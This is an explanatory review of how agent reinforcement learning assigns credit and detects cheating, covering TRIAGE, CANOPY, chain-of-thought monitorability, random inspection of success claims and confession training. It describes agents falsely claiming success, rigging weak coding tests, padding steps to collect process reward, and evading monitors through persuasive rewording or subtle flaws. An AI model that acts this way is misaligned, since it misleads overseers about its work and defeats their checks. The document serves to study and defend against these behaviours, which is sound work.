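*TRIAGE* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors that GRPO makes because it gives every step in a run the same credit. GRPO reinforces useless steps in a successful run, such as looking up the same order four times before making the right refund, and it discourages useful steps in a failed run, such as reading the policy before refunding the wrong amount.

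Xu and colleagues argue that these errors are less likely to cancel out over many runs when the agent is exploring, such as by searching or reading a file, because it explores in both failed and successful runs. Training may therefore teach the agent to act before it has enough information.

Long tasks make the problem worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a single final reward as becoming sparser and noisier per step when runs get longer. Successes also become rare. An agent that must solve 20 subproblems, and solves each one half the time, succeeds about once in a million attempts.

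The survey cites earlier work on mathematics by Lightman and colleagues, in which reward models trained on labels for each step did significantly better than those trained on final answers alone. The step-by-step training took 800,000 human labels. A model judge can label steps much more cheaply, but this only helps if its labels are good enough.

### Sorting steps by their role

TRIAGE keeps the outcome reward and adds a small correction to each step. A judge assigns every step one of four roles, and each role has a fixed process reward. The credit for step k of run i is

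A(i, k) = A(i) + λ × c

where A(i) is the run's ordinary GRPO credit, c is the reward for the step's role, and λ controls the size of the correction. Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.2 in two of their environments and 0.4 in the third. In the table, half of the attempts at a task succeed, so GRPO's standardised credit is +1 for each success and −1 for each failure, and λ is 0.2.

| Role | Example from the refund task | Process reward c | Credit if the run succeeds | Credit if the run fails |
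|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | Issues the authorised refund | +1 | +1.20 | −0.80 |
| Useful exploration | Reads the refund policy for the first time | +0.5 | +1.10 | −0.90 |
| No progress | Opens a page that neither helps nor harms | −0.1 | +0.98 | −1.02 |
| Regression | Looks up the same order again | −0.5 | +0.90 | −1.10 |

The method then rescales these values across the batch, which preserves their order. At this setting, a harmful step in a successful run still gets most of the credit a useful one gets, so TRIAGE reduces the two errors without removing them. The correction matters more when all attempts at a task have the same result, because ordinary GRPO credit is then zero and the judge's labels supply the entire training signal for that task.

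The judge is Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on. It is given the step and up to five pairs of actions and observations on either side, but not whether the run succeeded, which should stop it from just repeating the outcome.

Xu and colleagues tested TRIAGE on household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), shopping in a simulated store (WebShop) and questions that require searching (Search-QA). The table gives success rates for an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. A separate verifier decided whether each run had succeeded.

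| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6% | 70.1% | 43.3% |
| GRPO, twice as many training steps | 83.7% | 73.4% | not tested |
| GRPO plus one progress score per step from the same judge | 84.8% | 72.1% | 45.9% |
| TRIAGE, judge without reasoning | 76.8% | 65.4% | 45.0% |
| TRIAGE | 87.5% | 77.2% | 48.1% |

The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are averages of ten training runs, so they are more reliable than the Search-QA figures, which come from single runs. A smaller agent gained more, rising from 37.5% to 55.9% on WebShop. Calling the judge made each training step take about 1.9 times as long, but GRPO did not catch up even when it trained for longer in total.

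The results depend heavily on the judge. Xu and colleagues compared the judge's labels with two annotators' hand labels for 135 steps. The hardest task was finding regressions inside successful runs, where the judge's F1 was 86% with reasoning and 29% without. With the weaker judge, the agent did worse on ALFWorld and WebShop than it did with no step rewards.

Steps can also be credited without a judge. GiGPO, an earlier method, compares actions that different runs took from the same state. It matched TRIAGE on ALFWorld at 87.8%, but did worse on WebShop and doesn't work on Search-QA, where the same state almost never recurs. All three environments are simple compared with real office or software work. After training with TRIAGE, completed runs averaged about 22 steps on ALFWorld and seven on WebShop, so the results don't show how well TRIAGE would work on runs of 200 steps.

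### More attempts instead of more rewards

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) defends outcome-only rewards. It argues that small open models seem to hit a ceiling with these rewards because of two aspects of how developers train them.

One is "signal starvation". GRPO learns from a task only if some attempts succeed and others fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains both is

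P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent completes a task 5% of the time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. With small groups of attempts, the agent learns nothing from most hard tasks. Earlier researchers who found hard tasks harmful sometimes dropped them.

The other cause is "policy drift", in which the agent's behaviour narrows until it stops trying anything new. This happens because developers have a limited number of tasks with reliable checks and reuse each one many times. The paper's training method, CANOPY, counters this by using each batch of runs for only one update and penalising the model for moving too far from its starting version. It also gives every token the agent wrote equal weight, so that long runs in which the agent recovers from mistakes count fully.

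The reward is 1 if the run passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. There is no partial credit because an agent can pass some tests while taking an approach that will never work.

Training Qwen3-14B on 90 AppWorld tasks, with 32 attempts per task in each of 90 updates (about 259,000 runs in total), raised its success rate from 32.4% to 83.2% on the ordinary test tasks and from 19.7% to 66.1% on a harder set that includes unfamiliar apps. The trained agent topped AppWorld's public leaderboard in February 2026. With some changes to the settings, the same approach raised a 9-billion-parameter model from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

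*Explore More, Drift Less* also reports the effect of changing one part of the AppWorld method at a time. Cutting the attempts from 32 to 8 lowered the success rate by 16.4 points, and using each batch for two updates lowered it by 17.4. Replacing the pass-or-fail reward with the share of tests passed lowered it by only 1.8. The researchers ran each variant once, so the 1.8-point difference may be noise.

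That comparison doesn't contradict the TRIAGE results, because a share of tests passed is partial credit for the result, and the researchers never tried a judge's labels on individual steps. Xu and colleagues gave ordinary GRPO more training steps but not more attempts per task. A useful experiment would add TRIAGE's labels to CANOPY with 32 attempts. If the gain from the labels disappeared, that would suggest they mainly make up for too few attempts.

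The case for outcome-only rewards also depends on who reports the outcome. In CANOPY's experiments, hidden tests check AppWorld's final state and run the repaired software, so an agent gets no reward for merely claiming success. The AppWorld agents that Advani studied often wrote "success" after failing. A grader that relied on these claims would have rewarded the failed runs, and 32 attempts instead of 8 would only have produced more false claims to reinforce. CANOPY's result supports rewarding verified outcomes, but not the agent's claims about them.

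### When success is too rare to find

More attempts help only if the agent sometimes succeeds. For small p, the paper's approximation for the number of attempts needed to get a mixed group with probability P is ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p). An 80% chance takes about 32 attempts when p is 5%, but about 1,600 when p is 0.1%.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a simulated task in which the agent needs more than 12 million samples to succeed once. Methods that use only outcome rewards fail completely on this task. The paper's method divides a long task into intermediate points that the agent learns to reach, and the paper includes a proof that this can still lead to the best policy under the outcome reward.

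Outcome-only training therefore seems a sensible default when a program can check the result and the starting model completes the task in at least a few percent of attempts. For harder tasks, a developer needs an intermediate signal, easier tasks to start on, or examples for the model to imitate. According to *The Horizon Gap*, the best choice also depends on the model's size. In one set of experiments it covers, smaller models benefited from rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones learned faster from simpler, dense rewards.

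### Steps performed for show

An agent trained on process rewards may learn to collect them. Suppose the refund agent earns 1 for the correct refund and 0.1 for each lookup that the judge considers useful. It would earn 1.3 for three lookups and a correct refund, but 1.5 for fifteen lookups and no refund, so training favours an agent that keeps investigating and never issues the refund.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that this problem cannot arise when the best action for the final result leads to more total process reward over the rest of the run than any worse action. The comparison uses this total rather than the score of the individual step. If a worse action leads to the highest total, maximising process reward makes the agent worse at the task. If a worse action ties with the best one, the agent may choose either.

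One remedy is potential-based shaping. The developer assigns a value to each state of the task and gives the agent a reward equal to the change in value at each step. If knowing the refund policy adds 0.1 to a state's value, the agent gets 0.1 the first time it reads the policy and nothing for reading it again. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the difference between the last state's value and the first's. If all runs share the same starting value and the same final value, this total is the same for every run, so the agent gets feedback along the way without any change to which run is best.

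TRIAGE discourages repetition differently, by treating a repeated lookup as a regression. Its agents finished tasks in fewer steps than those trained with GRPO (10% fewer on ALFWorld and 15% fewer on WebShop), so there is no sign of padding in these environments. But the judge sees only the five steps before and after the one it is grading. If the agent repeated a lookup after 20 steps, the judge could mistake it for useful exploration.

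Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may overvalue exploration that merely looks plausible. They also warn that step scores without defined roles can give an agent too much credit for a plausible account of its actions. In Lang and colleagues' terms, an agent that uses its steps to look thorough is overjustifying.

### Valid routes that look wrong

A process reward can also teach an agent to avoid good methods that the judge doesn't recognise. For example, the refund agent might start by searching the customer's past refunds and discover that the shop has already paid her. A judge that expects a policy lookup might label the search a regression. An outcome reward would treat this route the same as any other that ended correctly.

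The penalty's size determines how much damage such mistakes do. When Xu and colleagues doubled both λ and the regression penalty on WebShop, success fell from 77.2% to 71.8%, erasing most of the gain over ordinary GRPO. They attribute the drop to punishing steps that the judge had wrongly labelled as regressions. Removing the regression penalty also reduced success, to 73.1%, so a developer has to set the penalty between these extremes, at a level that suits the judge's accuracy.

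The risk is greater because the judge sees only a short window of the run. An agent may read a file early and need its contents much later, when that step is outside the window.

### Rewarding the written reasoning

An agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes between actions, is the part of the record most likely to reveal why it did something. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A model's monitorability is how reliably an observer can detect its mistakes or unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

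If the reasoning affects the reward, training favours reasoning that the grader scores highly. The agent may behave better, or it may misbehave as before and write less about it. A grader that lowers the score for admitting to cheating rewards both changes equally, so the developer could lose the evidence of cheating while the cheating continues.

OpenAI does not show its automated graders the model's written reasoning during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company considers monitorability a core part of the argument that such a run is safe.

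### Reasoning that OpenAI graded by accident

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had broken this practice. Redwood Research, which saw the company's investigation before publication, discusses it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. During parts of the training of recent models, the language models that scored runs could read the agent's chain of thought. OpenAI discovered this after building a system to detect such exposure and running it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, an affected grader scored 1.5% of runs, though the reviewer could not tell whether that percentage covered all of the model's reinforcement learning or only part of it.

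Anthropic had made the same mistake on a larger scale, exposing the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem and noted that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on monitoring the reasoning.

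OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect on its models' monitorability. It had three kinds of evidence:

- Graders that saw the reasoning gave similar scores to graders that did not. Any difference was too small to separate from the effect of slightly rewording the grader's prompt.
- The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found its score unaffected, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
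- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately exposed reasoning to graders, and the properties of the reasoning that it measured did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare effects. Suppose a model wrote about a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader lowered the score only in those. With 1.5% of all runs affected, that would be 15 runs in a million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). Such a small difference would not show up in the comparison of graders, and the monitorability score might not change either. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had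 suppressed this kind of statement.

So little pressure could still matter if there were enough training, but OpenAI does not publish the amount. The reviewer guessed that it might involve ten trillion tokens. Even a tiny affected share of that could exceed the total number of training tokens in most published research on the subject. OpenAI's experiments partly address this, but they tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and rare admissions could respond to training at a different rate. The reviewer suggested that OpenAI test those admissions directly.

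Even in the pessimistic case, the reviewer expected the reasoning to keep revealing harmful actions as the model took them. The reasoning would be more likely to stop providing early evidence that a model has bad goals, including goals it has not acted on. The reviewer also noted that some of OpenAI's reassurances rest on information it did not share, so its argument would not convince someone who suspected selective reporting.

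### Withholding the reasoning is not enough to protect it

Keeping the text from graders removes only the most direct pressure on it. Rewards based on the agent's output can also affect how it reasons, because training changes the likelihood of everything the agent wrote. TRIAGE likewise applies the credit for a step to all the text the agent generated in that turn. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on habits of reasoning that are hard to monitor. Redwood's reviewer thought either effect could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading.

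Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied these influences at OpenAI through two indirect measures: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how much it can control the reasoning it does write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. They call both measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

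### What a training grader loses

A grader that follows OpenAI's practice sees the agent's tool calls, tool results and reply, but not its reasoning. Many faults can be caught just as well without the reasoning, and Ghafouri's judges did at least as well overall without it.

The loss is greater when the fault lies in the agent's reasons. Fu observed coding agents that stopped early, and only their reasoning showed that they were aiming for the minimum that would pass. A grader that saw the reasoning could penalise this, but training would then discourage agents from writing such thoughts as well as from acting on them. A grader used in training should therefore perhaps not see the reasoning, even though it may be the most informative part of the record.

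Developers can still learn from the reasoning without scoring it. During training in 2025, OpenAI used a monitor to read an agent's reasoning and actions, and discovered two ways of cheating that affected nearly all of the training environments. Developers can repair the environments without putting direct pressure on the reasoning. Discarding the flagged runs before training would put pressure on it, because the agent would then learn only from runs whose reasoning had passed the monitor.

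## Combining cheap grading with fuller inspection

OpenAI's monitor read the agent's reasoning without scoring it. A developer can also limit how much of the rest of the record it inspects, either by grading every final message and reading the full transcript of only some runs, or by checking only the agent's claims. Researchers have trained models with partial inspection, and with a separately rewarded "confession" in which the model reports its own failings. They have tested claim-by-claim checking only on finished reports.

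### Inspecting a random sample

Suppose a cheap grader reads only the final message, scoring 1 for any claim of success and 0 for an admission of failure. The developer fully inspects a share q of the claims. Inspection catches a false claim with probability d, and a caught claim scores −P instead of 1. On average, a false claim then scores

(1 − qd) × 1 + qd × (−P) = 1 − qd(1 + P)

The false claim pays unless qd(1 + P) exceeds 1. With d = 0.8 and P = 3, q must exceed about 0.31.

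Inspection also lowers honest agents' reward when it wrongly rejects true claims. If it rejects a share f of them, the average loss per true claim is qf(1 + P). With f = 0.05, the loss is about 0.06, so the average reward for a real success is about 0.94.

At the earlier prices of $0.006 for grading a message and $0.80 for grading a 200-step transcript, grading a claim of success costs 0.006 + 0.3125 × 0.80, or about $0.26, on average. That is about a third of the price of inspecting every run. An admission of failure scores 0 anyway, so it needs no inspection.

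The table shows how the minimum inspection rate depends on d when P = 3 and f = 0.05.

| Catch rate d | Minimum inspection rate q | Cost per claim of success | Average loss to a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 26% | $0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 31% | $0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 42% | $0.34 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 63% | $0.51 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 100% | $0.81 | 0.20 |

Below a catch rate of 0.25, even inspecting every run would not make honesty pay.

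A heavier penalty lowers the cost. With P = 9 and d = 0.8, q has to exceed only 0.125, and the cost falls to about $0.11. The average loss to a true claim stays the same, because it always equals f/d at the minimum inspection rate. But the loss falls more heavily on fewer claims. About 6 in 1,000 true claims score −9 with P = 9, compared with about 16 in 1,000 that score −3 with P = 3.

Inspecting more often than the minimum rate also affects agents that are unsure whether they succeeded. At q = 0.5, a false claim averages −0.6 and a true one 0.9, so claiming success is worthwhile only if the agent has at least a 40% chance of being right.

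*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) applies the same deterrence rule to audits of private data and shows the danger of hidden retries. If a cheater has a 10% chance of being caught on each attempt but can secretly make five attempts and keep the best, the chance of being caught falls to 1 in 100,000. A developer should therefore choose which runs to inspect only after the agent has sent its final message.

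### Why the catch rate may fall during training

The catch rate is an average over the false claims the agent currently makes, and training changes which false claims it makes. Suppose 80% of the false claims contradict a plain error message, and inspection catches 95% of these. The other 20% involve a subtle flaw, and inspection catches 20% of those. The overall catch rate is then 80%.

With q = 0.35 and P = 3, a plain false claim earns an average reward of −0.33 and a subtle one earns 0.72, so training discourages plain false claims and reinforces subtle ones. As a result, d falls from about 0.58 when the two kinds are equally common to 0.2 when only subtle ones remain. The developer may see fewer caught claims and mistakenly conclude that the agent has become honest.

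Training can also favour more persuasive wording, as with a judge that reads only the message. To track these changes, a developer can plant several kinds of fault and measure the catch rate for each.

### Training with partial inspection

The grader's records cannot replace inspection. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a fixed grader that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Training would produce the same prompts, answers and scores whether or not some accepted answers were wrong, so a monitor with no other knowledge of what is correct cannot detect the errors. They also show that inspecting some of the accepted answers can reduce errors and increase correct answers, provided the correction outweighs the pressure from the grader's reward. Their experiments, including one with a language model, support this.

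Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, compared ways of choosing what to inspect. They used GRPO to train models with 3 and 4 billion parameters on two kinds of coding task, each with a weak test that the model could cheat. In one, a program could supply its own test function, and in the other, it could change the number it was supposed to reach. A stronger check caught both kinds of cheating. The models already cheated in about a quarter of attempts before training, which lasted 40 steps.

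A caught cheat scored as far below an ordinary failure as an uncaught one scored above it, so P = 1. Li and colleagues assume that the stronger check is reliable, so d is about 1, and under the rule they needed to inspect more than half of the passing attempts at random. On the first kind of task they inspected a third, and random inspection failed.

| Which passing attempts the stronger check inspected | Cheating in the last ten steps |
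|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single attempts at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Whole groups, those with the fewest passes first | Near zero |

GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, which is the set of attempts at the same task. An uncaught cheat therefore gains most when few other attempts in its group pass, so inspecting those groups first removes the largest rewards for cheating. This method also needed only about half as many inspections as the random methods, because fewer attempts passed as cheating disappeared.

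Full inspection eliminated cheating only when combined with the penalty. When Li and colleagues inspected every passing attempt but scored detected cheating the same as an ordinary failure, the cheating rate in the last ten steps ranged from 1% to 21% across three training runs. This fits the arithmetic, since with P = 0 a false claim never scores less than an admission.

But a heavier penalty did not make up for too little inspection. With 10% of passes inspected and P = 4, cheating fell to 2% about halfway through training, rose to 10% by the end, and reached 45% within ten more steps. Many versions of GRPO also limit the effect of very low scores, because they divide each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's scores. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a group of eight contains four cheats and four honest failures. Catching one cheat and giving it a very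 low score puts the three uncaught cheats further above the average than the honest failures.

A developer who grades final messages could use the same ordering by counting how many messages for each task report success. If seven report failure and one reports a refund, the developer should inspect that attempt first. Li and colleagues did not test this. Their stronger check was cheap and accurate, but a transcript judge makes mistakes, and a false alarm does the most harm when it rejects the only real success on a hard task.

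### Letting a detector choose the runs

A detector can direct inspection towards false claims. If it flags a share r of them and the developer inspects every flagged run, false claims no longer benefit the agent when rd(1 + P) exceeds 1. Advani's classifier caught 72% of false successes while flagging 10% of runs. With d = 0.8 and P = 3, rd(1 + P) is 0.72 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.3, well above 1, at a cost of about $0.09 per run.

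The agent can undo this by changing its wording. The same classifier flagged only 20% of honest failure reports that a model had rewritten as confident claims of success, which gives 0.64, so the agent would again gain from false claims. Inspecting a random 31% of the unflagged runs as well would prevent this, but would raise the cost to about $0.31 per run, more than random inspection alone. Inspecting a random 5% would not deter false claims, but would let the developer notice when the classifier had started to miss them, at a cost of about $0.12 per run.

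The 4-billion-parameter critic from Wang and colleagues could do the detector's job, since it reads a coding transcript in about a second. They trained it on about 150,000 stretches of real users' sessions with OpenHands, a coding agent. Each stretch starts with a user's request and ends when the agent says it has finished. Only a few per cent had an outcome label, which was the share of the agent's code that survived in the final merged version. The checklist labels written by o3 covered every stretch, so the critic learned to predict both kinds of label.

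On sessions outside the training data, the critic predicted whether the code survived with an AUROC of 0.69. A critic trained only on benchmark runs scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance. The first critic reads at most the last 64,000 tokens of a stretch. More than a tenth of stretches are longer than that, and in those it misses the beginning, which includes the user's request.

Wang and colleagues tested the critic mainly on finished runs. On SWE-bench tasks that agents solved in some attempts but not others, choosing the attempt the critic rated highest out of eight succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. They also used the critic to select 3,673 stretches for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. The fine-tuned agent solved 239 of 500 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 233 before fine-tuning and 231 after fine-tuning on random stretches.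 A difference of six tasks could easily be chance. An agent fine-tuned on stretches whose code had survived solved 252. Wang and colleagues suggest using the critic as a reward for reinforcement learning but report no such experiment.

### Checking each claim against the log

Mohammadi's step judge accepted most invented promises even though it had the whole record. One remedy is to make the judge check the message claim by claim. The faulty refund reply claims that the refund went through, that it was €108, and that a courier will collect the item. A model lists these claims, looks for tool output that supports each one, and judges each one separately.

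*AgenticFinBench* (2026), which tests agents on financial questions, fixes the list of claims before checking starts, so the auditing model cannot drop or merge any. It records separately whether the agent's log supports a claim and whether the claim is true. The courier promise, for example, would lack support in the log even if the shop did send couriers.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) requires every finding to cite its source, such as a log entry. Programs check simple facts, such as whether the agent called a tool and in what order events happened. A second model call then receives only the claim and the cited material, so the first model's reasoning cannot influence it. Programs can catch some false claims almost by themselves. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reported "All tests pass" when it had only read and searched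 files.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, tested this approach on reports that coding agents had given real users. They compared 435 reports with the logs and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In an earlier set of claims that agents had retracted when users challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, though the agent had often done some real work. One agent reported "Done" after merging its changes and passing 225 tests, but it had pushed the result to the wrong branch.

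Their detector runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and looks for the kinds of error found in those earlier cases. They compared it with the same model, also given the log but asked only "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

| | Share of flagged claims that were unfaithful | Share of unfaithful claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detector with specific checks | 91% | 87% |
| Same model with the simple question | 79% | 60% |

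As in Mohammadi's experiment, access to the log was therefore not enough. The detector's figures may somewhat overstate its performance, since the same researchers designed it and labelled the reports.

Small error rates per claim add up over a report. The detector wrongly flagged 2.2% of accurate claims, and the reports averaged about six claims each. If errors are independent, a fully accurate six-claim report has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. With f = 0.13 and d = 0.87, an honest success would lose about 0.15 at the minimum inspection rate, more than twice the earlier figure. A developer could reduce this loss by penalising only claims that affect whether the user accepts the work. Some alarms are also debatable. For example, the detector rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not checked, although the command normally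 creates it.

Claim checking can be expensive. According to *VeriCUA*, its tool-using verifier makes tens of calls per run and costs roughly ten times as much as a judge that makes one call. If an inspection cost $8 instead of $0.80, inspecting 31% of runs would cost an average of about $2.50 across all runs, three times the cost of having an ordinary judge read every transcript.

The log can also be incomplete. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent's signed and unaltered log records three external emails, but the mail gateway shows four sent from the agent's account. If the agent reported sending three, a check against the log would not catch the error.

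Yang and colleagues did not use their detector in training, and warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

### Scoring the report and the result separately

Yang and colleagues also recommend scoring the report's accuracy separately from the task's result. The Universal Verifier keeps two scores for a similar reason, although its process score measures effort. If both scores feed into one reward, how a developer combines them matters.

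| How the run ends | Result | Report | Scores multiplied | Scores added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed, accurate report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Task failed, agent admits it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Task failed, agent claims success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the result score by an honesty score, as τ-bench does with its own two checks, gives an agent that admits failure the same score as one that falsely claims success. Adding the scores rewards the admission and still gives the agent a reason to complete the task, but this works only if the result score comes from something other than the agent's message.

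An agent could also earn a high report score by saying very little. To test for this, Yang and colleagues propose grading three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate, and one too cautious. The result score should be the same for all three, and the report score should be highest for the accurate one. They have not yet run this test.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking with fully separate rewards for its answers and its confessions. After answering a request, the model was then instructed to write a confession that listed the requirements, assessed whether the answer met each one, and noted any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored only the confession, for accuracy and completeness, and admitting to cheating did not lower the reward for the answer.

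On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The 4.4% appears to be a share of all cases. If so, the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher.

In its two posts about the method, OpenAI does not say whether the judge saw the model's reasoning or tool calls. The judge did not need labels showing whether the model had complied, so developers could add confessions to ordinary training tasks.

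One experiment deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge's accuracy on the letters fell during training. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation.

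Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, attribute this to how hard lying is compared with being honest. Suppose that cheating fools the judge half the time and an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 10% of the time. Cheating then gets more reward on the task. In the confession, denying the cheating would also work half the time, but an honest admission is easy to support with evidence, so it probably convinces the judge more often.

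The letter contained everything the judge needed to check an admission, but when a refund agent admits that a payment failed, the judge needs the tool log to check it. Without the log, the judge would have to trust the admission, and training might reward agents for admitting faults they had not committed.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to name the requirement it had broken. Confessions appeared to get worse on a test of whether the model deliberately underperforms, though most of those cases were borderline. Confessions were often less useful for monitoring than the model's written reasoning, but adding them helped in some cases.

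If a developer used confessions to pick runs for punishment, it would remove the incentive to confess, because an admission could lead to an inspection and a score of −3. But if admissions go unpunished, the agent keeps its reward for the false claim, and OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. A developer could use both inspections and confessions by choosing which runs to inspect without looking at the confessions, and reading the confessions to find tasks and graders that need repair.
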